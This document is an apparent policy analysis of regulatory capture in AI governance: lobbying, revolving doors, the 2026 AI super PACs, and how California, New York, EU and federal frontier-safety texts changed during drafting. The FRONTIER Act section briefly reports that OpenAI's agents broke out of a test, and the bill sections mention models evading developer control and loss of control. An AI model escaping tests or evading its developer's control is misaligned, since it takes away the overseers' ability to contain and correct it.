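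One study found 249 instances of capture. Some of the most frequent involved companies disregarding existing laws on copyright, privacy, competition or labour, or stretching their meaning. Discussions of capture tend to focus on lobbying, but a company can also change policy without persuading anyone, by ignoring a rule until officials stop enforcing it. One of Wei's interviewees called this "the kind of Uber model", after Uber's treatment of taxi regulators.

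The total depends heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the team's own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. For moves between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. The team built its own collection from stories about regulation and industry narratives, so a high count was likely. It kept only Reuters stories whose headlines contained certain words, such as "antitrust" and "rule", which biased that sample towards open legal disputes and away from quiet meetings.

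Coders also found the mechanisms hard to tell apart. Before discussing their answers, the two coders marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. Birhane and her co-authors state they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify what causes it. A private meeting counts as an instance even if the official ignored everything the company said.

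### Written comments to regulators

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, anyone may send it written comments, which the agency must consider. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 such comments and found that, in comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. These findings weaken the concern that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Wei's interviews also weaken it, because only one expert mentioned companies overloading officials with information.

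The result is less reassuring when trade associations are included. These associations, which usually represent companies, cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses and more than three times as many legal sources, so companies may leave the detailed legal work to them.

Citations also measure only published evidence. A frontier developer can state what it knows about its unreleased models in a comment or a meeting without citing anything, so the study is weak evidence about the information that only developers have.

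Tran and her co-authors could not trace the comments' effect on final rules, because many of the proposals have not yet produced any. They cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules on all subjects. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups while rejecting their requests, so a company cited throughout a final rule may not have influenced it. Love explains these citations as a way of preparing for lawsuits.

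### Lobbying and changes of job

Most lobbying takes place outside these formal procedures. The campaign group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, found that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. Senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry.

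Companies that specialize in frontier AI spent relatively little on lobbying at first. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times its 2023 total, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million, though this covered every subject it lobbied on. In the European Union, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found in 2025 that technology companies and their associations were declaring €151 million a year in lobbying spending, a third more than in 2023. That figure covers all digital policy, and the declarations don't show how much of it concerned AI.

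American lobbying disclosure forms have a similar gap. A company names the bills it lobbied on and gives its total spending for the quarter, but it does not have to say how much it spent on each bill or whether it supported or opposed it. The missing positions matter because, according to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

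Companies can also hire people who used to make policy. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. Two of Wei's interviewees independently mentioned that O later lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

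The aide's move may have won Microsoft its second seat, but a company of its size could have got one anyway. Birhane and colleagues found ten such moves in their 100 articles, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Wei's experts disagreed about how much the practice mattered in 2024. Others expected it to grow once AI rules were in force, and one said that companies would seek out the people who wrote the first rules because of their connections.

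People and money also move from industry into government. Companies can pay for technical staff in government offices that have no budget for them. The former congressional staffer told Wei that extra expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This may be because the new staff bring the industry's assumptions with them, or because they notice when a clause would not work.

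### Two networks with opposite aims

Election spending is the newest of these channels and the easiest to measure. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other on AI in 2026, each with one arm supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans.

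| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override stricter state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, through an affiliated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on candidates | $37.6 million | About $41 million |

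Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political network, which had spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates of both parties and punish hostile ones. Its leaders promised that "candidates who grasp the stakes can expect us to help", NOTUS reported. The four donors in the table gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs had raised, according to *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed. Fortune (2025) also named Joe Lonsdale, the investor who later warned of an AI oligopoly, as a supporter.

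Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Former members of Congress, one from each party, run its two arms. It had spent $20.8 million by July, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. The final figure in the table, about $41 million for Public First, is an inference. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts all AI super PAC spending on House and Senate seats at $79 million, and about $41 million remains after subtracting Leading the Future's spending, assuming groups outside the two networks spent little.

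Super PACs must name their donors, but each network also has an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its super PACs have reported far less, and donations to its nonprofit may help explain the difference. The anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $30 million from undisclosed sources for Public First's nonprofit, in addition to $20 million from Anthropic.

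*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit money on the condition that none of it go to elections. The gifts could still increase the nonprofit's campaign spending, because if they pay for its research and staff, it can put more of its other donors' money into campaigns.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits of this kind. The total shows how much the industry is willing to pay for political influence, but it overstates the pressure in any one direction because it includes money from donors who were trying to defeat each other's candidates.

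### What the election money won

The two networks took opposite sides in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, in which Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, came second. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's account. Sledge's analysis of federal filings gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million.

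Leading the Future defeated its target, but the seat went to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The group may still have frightened other legislators. Public First lost despite outspending its opponent by almost two to one.

Both networks spent most heavily in the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a close race was $5.2 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

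Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. Opposition to AI is one explanation, and anger over data centres helped some Democrats, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). But Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, so many of these Republicans might have lost even if AI had not been an issue. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

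A super PAC can make weak results look strong by supporting candidates who are already expected to win. Fairshake announced that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, about as many as would be expected by chance. White also found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive general-election races to be called.

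### Finding out whether influence changes policy

The money may have had an effect despite the poor election record. White argues that much of the power of such networks comes from legislators' fear of them. If a legislator drops a safety bill after seeing $8.2 million spent against Bores, that effect won't appear in vote counts or election results. The effect may also be smaller than it looks, because donors choose candidates who already agree with them. A senator backed by Leading the Future who votes to override state AI laws might have voted the same way without the money.

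Spending seems to buy access. In an experiment published in 2016 by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told only some of them that the people attending were donors. Senior policymakers took part three to four times as often when their offices had been told. The experiment did not measure what policymakers did after the meetings, so it does not show whether access changes votes.

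Leading the Future announced in 2025 that it would begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The first three have since enacted frontier safety laws. The network did not stop those laws, but this doesn't show whether they would have been stricter without it.

Proving capture requires better evidence that compares what happened with a credible account of what would have happened without the companies' influence. Researchers could follow a bill through its drafts and match each change to dated meetings and company proposals. They could also check whether legislators who narrowly won with a network's support later voted differently from similar legislators who won without it. Internal emails could show what a company asked for and what an official did about it, though these usually become public only through lawsuits or leaks.

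A 2018 study of US patent examiners is a model for research on how officials' moves into industry jobs affect regulation. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that this leniency led the office to issue lower-quality patents. They could separate favouritism from honest judgement because examiners in one office make thousands of similar decisions about many firms. AI regulators have made far too few decisions for such a comparison, so for now the best evidence must come from the drafting history of individual bills.

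## Whether AI laws have been changed in the companies' favour

A bill's successive drafts show what changed, and a dated letter sometimes shows who asked for the change. But drafts are imperfect evidence, because a legislator may accept a company's edit because it is right, and a clause that everyone thought too risky to propose won't appear in any draft.

The table covers three American state bills and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

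| Text | Earlier version | Later version | Who wanted the change | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | State can seek fines before any harm; new state agency | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat; no new agency; then a veto | Anthropic asked for edits; Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill | All covered developers |
| SB 53 (California) | Compulsory outside evaluation | Developers disclose whether they used an outside evaluator | Industry opponents of audits | Covered developers, especially those without evaluators |
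| RAISE Act (New York) | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models; fines of up to $30 million | No ban; fines of up to $3 million | Governor Hochul, after industry objections | Large developers; makers of cheap models |
| EU code | Every signatory assesses large-scale discrimination; outside evaluation | Discrimination optional; outside evaluation with exceptions | Developers objected to outside evaluation | Developers that sign |

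### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI texts by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the bill put duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors. Developers had to be able to shut down their models completely, including copies and modified versions, a requirement known as the kill switch. The attorney general could also sue over poor precautions before any harm had occurred.

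In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the legislature asking for amendments. Its letter, which the San Francisco Chronicle published, recommended "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state would punish companies that caused catastrophes instead of deciding beforehand how they must prevent them. In August an Assembly committee amended the bill so that the attorney general could not seek fines unless there was harm or an imminent threat. It also dropped a planned state agency and the penalties for perjury. Wiener credited Anthropic with several of these changes.

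According to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, Dario Amodei said in a long post on 7 December 2026 that he wrote several alternative designs for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, drafted most of the letter and telephoned the governor. He said he did this because a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and the others hated the bill.

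Few cases link a company's request to a bill's wording so directly. The weaker enforcement helped every covered developer, which fits corrosive capture. It doesn't fit entry-barrier capture, since the same amendments exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on further training of an existing model. Whether the public lost depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Amodei was right about the veto, a weaker law was better than the likely alternative of no law. But Governor Newsom vetoed the bill despite the concessions.

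When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law aimed at the largest models could create "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to large developers. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to tell the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk. That partly met his objection, but lawmakers dropped the clause. His stated reason therefore explains the veto poorly. Industry opposition may explain it better, although some academics and members of Congress had also urged him to reject the bill.

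SB 1047's kill switch, a compulsory shutdown power, does not appear in the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. Its absence is limited evidence of industry influence, because a provision that extreme could have failed without much lobbying. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 overbearing, and the EU's negotiators never considered a kill switch.

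### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned experts to advise on a new law. Their June 2025 report supported outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. The report is a published account of the public interest from before the final bargaining, and accusations of capture usually lack such an account.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was amended in July 2025 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but that requirement was removed before the final vote. The enacted law requires them only to disclose whether they used one. On 8 September Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported. But the final text kept whistleblower protection, and it made the bill stricter by lowering the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

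By Carpenter and Moss's test, the removal of the audit duty is fairly good evidence of corrosive capture. The governor's own experts had favoured outside evaluation, companies had opposed the duty, and the text moved away from the experts' advice. But there is no proof that the companies' opposition caused the removal. Wiener may simply have wanted to avoid a second veto, although Dean Ball's view of the bill weakens that explanation. Ball had opposed SB 1047, but in August, when the audit duty was apparently still in SB 53, he thought the new bill had a realistic chance of becoming law and praised its "measure of legislative restraint", according to AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking With Tech Opposition*.

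The law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it did not create a barrier to entry. Anthropic praised the exemption for startups when it endorsed the bill. Dropping the audit requirement also helped a rival with no outside evaluators more than it helped a company that already used them.

### The RAISE Act between passage and signature

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it in December after agreeing amendments with its sponsors. The version the legislature passed banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law has no such ban, and its maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first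 fine fell from 2% of revenue to 0.2%.

The amendments also changed who had to comply. The earlier text covered models whose training used at least $100 million of computing. It also covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, probably because of R1, the cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The signed law uses California's revenue test and does not mention distillation. This spares developers with cheap models or low revenue, which makes the law less of a barrier to entry.

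Some of the changes made the law stricter. The final text added loss of control to the risks that developers must manage, and cut the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths to 50. It also requires a report within 24 hours if people face an imminent threat of death or serious injury. But CSIS notes that the signed law lacks the outside evaluation and whistleblower protection that were in the bill's first version.

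Anthropic's Jack Clark had complained in June that key definitions were unclear, that developers might get no chance to correct a fault, and that the fines were too high for technical violations. Hochul's amendments addressed at least the last complaint by lowering the fines. But she also had her own reasons to copy California, since one set of rules is easier to defend than two and President Trump had ordered a task force that December to challenge state AI laws in court. The lower fines and the removal of the ban suggest that the companies weakened the law, but there is not enough evidence to separate their influence from Washington's.

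### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The EU left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025 with comments from about 1,000 participants.

Outside evaluation caused one of the fiercest arguments. Industry representatives said that requiring it went beyond the AI Act, which treats it as optional. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group drafting the code's measures to reduce risk, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code keeps the requirement but lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception could apply often, because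 few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

The drafters also narrowed the list of risks. Earlier drafts would have required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made that assessment optional, which angered civil rights groups and some members of the European Parliament. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers had been invited to workshops with the drafters while other participants had no equivalent access.

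Companies had bargaining power here even without lobbying, because a voluntary code needs signatories and the drafters had to consider whether developers would refuse to sign. Meta refused despite the concessions, though it must still obey the AI Act itself. The drafts became weaker on discrimination and outside evaluation, so the changes lean towards corrosion. The European text can still be stricter than American law despite this weakening. CSIS judges that the EU's system covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

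### Why the laws that passed resemble industry practice

CSIS's main finding about the American states is that the heaviest proposals failed, while more modest ones "that mirror industrial practice have become law". Anthropic agrees, saying that SB 53 formalises practices responsible developers already follow. It argues that the law is valuable because it stops them from quietly abandoning those practices later.

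The resemblance between AI laws and companies' own practices does not show which side copied the other. Companies adopted some of their practices under pressure from governments, which collected safety commitments from 20 AI companies at the Seoul summit in 2024. The 10^26 threshold also came from government, in President Biden's 2023 executive order. CSIS describes the rules and the practices as evolving together, with the same small group of companies, academics and campaigners advising on several texts. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 before working on the European code.

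The comparison also includes a transparency framework that Anthropic published in 2025 to influence legislators. Legislators went further than this framework rather than simply copying it. It is the only text in the comparison that does not require security measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. Many of the bills also go beyond it by making developers keep records and report incidents.

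AI companies sometimes support more regulation, as Anthropic has in Illinois and Massachusetts. Illinois made outside audits compulsory in July 2026, and Amodei says that Anthropic played a key part in passing that law. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and safety groups have backed a Massachusetts bill that OpenAI objects to. OpenAI would prefer something closer to the Illinois law. Anthropic may be sincere, or it may expect the Massachusetts rules to cost OpenAI more. Whatever its motive, the two companies want different laws, so "what industry wants" is too vague a standard for judging these bills.

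Ball's concession that technology companies have seldom lobbied for legal barriers to competitors fits these histories. In California and New York, the size tests spared small developers, and none of the amendments described here added a duty that only newcomers would find expensive. But his remark doesn't answer the other charge, that companies have weakened the rules for everybody. They can do that without shutting out competitors, and the loss of the audit duty and the smaller fines suggest that they did.

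### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill closest to these state laws is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees that day. In the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors present it as a single national standard that leaves startups alone.

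The U.S. House bill *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two main tiers of developer, based on revenue and AI development spending measured over three years. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and must also let a licensed evaluator judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

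The bill covers only developers that meet both tests, so one that had spent $5 billion on a frontier model but sold nothing would fall outside both tiers. Anthropic's June Framework would have covered that developer on spending alone. The bill therefore burdens a rich newcomer less than Anthropic's own proposal would have, which is the opposite of what would happen if incumbents had shaped it to keep competitors out. But it could also leave a dangerous developer outside its rules.

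Safeguards are adequate under the bill if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model could pass. This test favours the most profitable models, and the developer usually knows most about the benefits. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could limit the problem by writing strict minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the bill orders the official to review every year.

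The official has less freedom to change which developers the law covers. Every two years, the official must consider whether to raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but cannot lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer operations, only Congress could bring those models back under the law. This one-way rule helps companies just below the thresholds, and it could gradually weaken the law even if nobody planned that.

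Elsewhere the bill is stricter than Anthropic asked for. The June Framework would require a report on a loss of control only if it killed or injured somebody, while the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical incident. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test days before the bill was introduced, and Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, cited the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

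Its sponsors also appear to have strengthened the bill while drafting it. The June discussion draft gave the government no veto over releases. The July bill would let the government stop the deployment of risky models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Scott Peters, another co-sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the text.

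Preemption remains the bill's most contested feature. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill would still override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could request some of the federal reports. Since the bill requires audits that California and New York do not, preemption might initially leave residents of those states better protected. The risk is that it would weaken regulation later by preventing states from adopting stricter rules.

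### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill among a few congressional offices when Politico published it on 16 October. The draft would require safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Its procedure for stopping a model has four steps:

1. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
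2. Commerce asks the federal district court in Washington for an order. It must show a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.
3. That risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.
4. The court decides without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

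The draft is unusual because it allows a model to be stopped only for imminent catastrophe, and only by one court, not by any other federal department, agency or officer. The figures it uses to define a catastrophic risk drew press coverage, for instance in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), but California's law and the FRONTIER Act use the same ones.

This is also narrower than the main option in Anthropic's June Framework, which let an agency forbid a release over missing reports or an unqualified evaluator. The October draft omits those grounds. Between the two texts, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls". Hashim concludes that the company was trying to protect itself from a capricious government. That motive is understandable, and requiring a court's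 approval is a reasonable safeguard against such treatment, but the requirement would also protect a reckless developer.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it directs the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. None of the incidents that developers disclosed in summer 2026 seems to have killed many people or caused $1 billion in damage, so Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen before it could act on them.

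Critics were equally unhappy that only Congress could tighten the draft's standard, since the Commerce Department could never define what counts as a safe model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the department writes the minimum requirements and reviews them every year. The draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. Nat Purser, of the AI auditing group AVERI, argued that a law which overrides so many state rules should at least be able to "evolve in time". Anthropic's request for a fixed standard is odd because the company expects AI to progress very quickly.

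Hashim lists some provisions in the draft that are better than those in the FRONTIER Act. It has more detail on how developers must secure their models, and it covers containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research. The summer's incidents made these dangers prominent. The company's expertise seems to have improved the draft's description of the risks, but its interests narrowed the government's power to respond to them.

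### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that he admitted the wording on preemption was "not precise enough". He promised to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. On blocking, he argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He also said that the company had taken its thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

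Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and rejects most of it. He thinks the government must be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He would prefer a formal power to do this, open to quick challenge, to the improvised use of export controls in June. Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on suspension by any other agency, unless another clause preserves those powers.

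In his December post, Amodei said that the text was less than a first draft, that congressional offices had asked for it, and that he had not read it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that, by his account, the team went beyond its task by producing a complete document with overly broad preemption. In October, however, an Anthropic spokesperson had told Politico that the bill represented the June Framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". These accounts are hard to reconcile, and legislators who received the document in the autumn had little reason to treat it as a rough draft.

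Amodei also argued that a law letting officials block any model at will may prove lenient because they never have to justify their choices, whereas having to convince a court pushes an agency towards stricter standards. This argument works for an agency that wants to act, but under Anthropic's draft, one that prefers to leave a developer alone never goes to court, so no judge reviews its decision not to act. Requiring the agency to explain publicly why it had not acted on an evaluator's warning would address that problem more directly.

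Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, responded to the post with a six-step sequence that starts with chief executives drafting the laws that will regulate them and ends with harm to consumers. He placed AI at about the third step, where politicians funded by the companies pass those laws. Anthropic's draft has not reached that step, because Congress has not adopted it. The draft is evidence of an attempt to weaken federal power over frontier models, and the attempt has so far mainly produced embarrassment. The more important test will be the Senate, where John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been negotiating their own bill. If clauses from Anthropic's draft appear in that bill, researchers will be able to match them word for word.

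### Who sets the federal testing thresholds

Until Congress acts, federal testing of frontier models depends on voluntary agreements. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has such agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Under them, the companies let the centre examine models before release. The agreements do not establish who decides how capable a model must be before the government tests it, so they do not support the claim, now in circulation, that five developers are helping to set the thresholds for testing their own models.

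The claim is plausible, given the centre's reliance on industry, but outsiders cannot confirm it while the administration's testing framework remains unpublished. If the five companies did help to choose the thresholds, either kind of capture could follow. They could set them just above their current models to avoid the tests, or base the requirements on tests they already run, so that a sixth developer would have to pay for new ones.

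## Whether safety rules shut out startups

Writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor costs roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Investors such as Andreessen and Horowitz therefore expect safety rules to protect large companies from small ones. American legislators have responded by exempting small developers from most duties. The investors could still be right if the exemptions miss some startups or if exempt startups pay indirectly.

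### Fixed costs and exemptions

Suppose a law costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a startup with revenue of $20 million, and 0.04% for a company with revenue of $5 billion. If the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, the startup pays nothing, and the heaviest burden is 0.4% of revenue, for a company just above the threshold. A company just below it has some reason to stay there, since growing from $499 million to $501 million would add $2 million in revenue and $2 million in costs. But few fast-growing companies would stop growing to avoid a cost of 0.4%.

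Revenue is also a poor measure of the compliance burden on a startup that trains its own frontier model. If the startup with $20 million in revenue has spent $200 million on training, the $2 million compliance cost adds only 1% to its training costs. The cost of computing power would keep out far more startups than the cost of compliance. The 10% figure better describes a startup that builds software on another company's model, but the frontier laws don't cover such a startup. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act leaves out companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

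### Who is above and below each line

Few developers publish how much computing they use, so the companies named in this table are estimates.

| Law | Who owes the main duties | Probably above the line | Probably below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Cohere, Mistral |
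| RAISE Act (New York) | Same test | Same | Same |
| Illinois law | Same test | Same | Same |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Above 10^26 operations; over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Same | Cohere, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | As above, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Same | Same |
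| EU AI Act, strictest duties | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or models the EU's AI Office designates | The same four and Mistral | Hugging Face |

Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS could identify only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, all made by OpenAI or xAI. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) also names Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists Google among the kinds of firms that SB 53 covers. One model above the threshold is enough for its developer to be covered. The group is still small. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten.

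A developer above 10^26 operations but below $500 million still has some duties under the state laws. It must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report for each new model. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists seven items for that report:

- the developer's website;
- a way to contact the developer;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
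- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any restrictions on its use.

Most developers already publish these facts, and the law accepts an ordinary model card as the report. Only large developers can be fined for missing documents or reports, and they also share the cost of the office that supervises them. In Illinois, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement, pay a fee and, from 2028, hire an auditor.

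Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, a change that California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists among those made to answer opponents. This spared companies with revenue between the two figures, which are more plausible challengers to OpenAI than a startup with $20 million in revenue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Its opposition is hard to explain if the bill gave large companies valuable protection from small competitors.

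A company that looks small can still exceed the revenue thresholds. *More on SB 53* notes that California counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue from outside AI. The laws also count affiliates' revenue, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors. New York and Illinois define an affiliate by control, so an ordinary minority investor should not count. But a startup bought by Google would lose its exemption on the day of the sale.

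The FRONTIER Act's spending test excludes more startups than its revenue test. Revenue of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, which a startup could reach soon after it began selling. Spending $1 billion on AI in the same period is much harder. Both upper tiers leave out well-funded developers without sales, which may include Safe Superintelligence, a company that raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

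Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The June discussion draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, but the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has no such exemption. The Commerce Department could also suspend a frontier model in an emergency, regardless of its developer's size. This is harsher on startups than the state laws, but a size exemption would make little sense for a model that was about to cause a catastrophe.

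The EU's test depends on the model and has no revenue exemption. By CSIS's count, about 15 models fell between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in May, so the strictest European duties applied to about six times as many models as the American compute threshold did. Lighter duties on documentation and copyright start at 10^23 operations, a level that Hugging Face's small SmolLM3 model slightly exceeds. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a startup that modifies an existing model generally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The claim that safety rules burden small developers therefore fits the EU's law better than the others in the table.

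### Published estimates of compliance costs

Most published estimates concern broader laws. When California's privacy regulator proposed that businesses assess the risks of how they handle personal data, its economists expected the work to take each business 120 hours in the first year. At the average wage they used, $56.40 an hour, that is about $6,800 per business, or $354 million if all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to comply. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), reports these figures but presents them as doubtful. AEI is a free-market think tank that tends to oppose such rules, but the regulator also has a reason to understate the cost of its own proposal.

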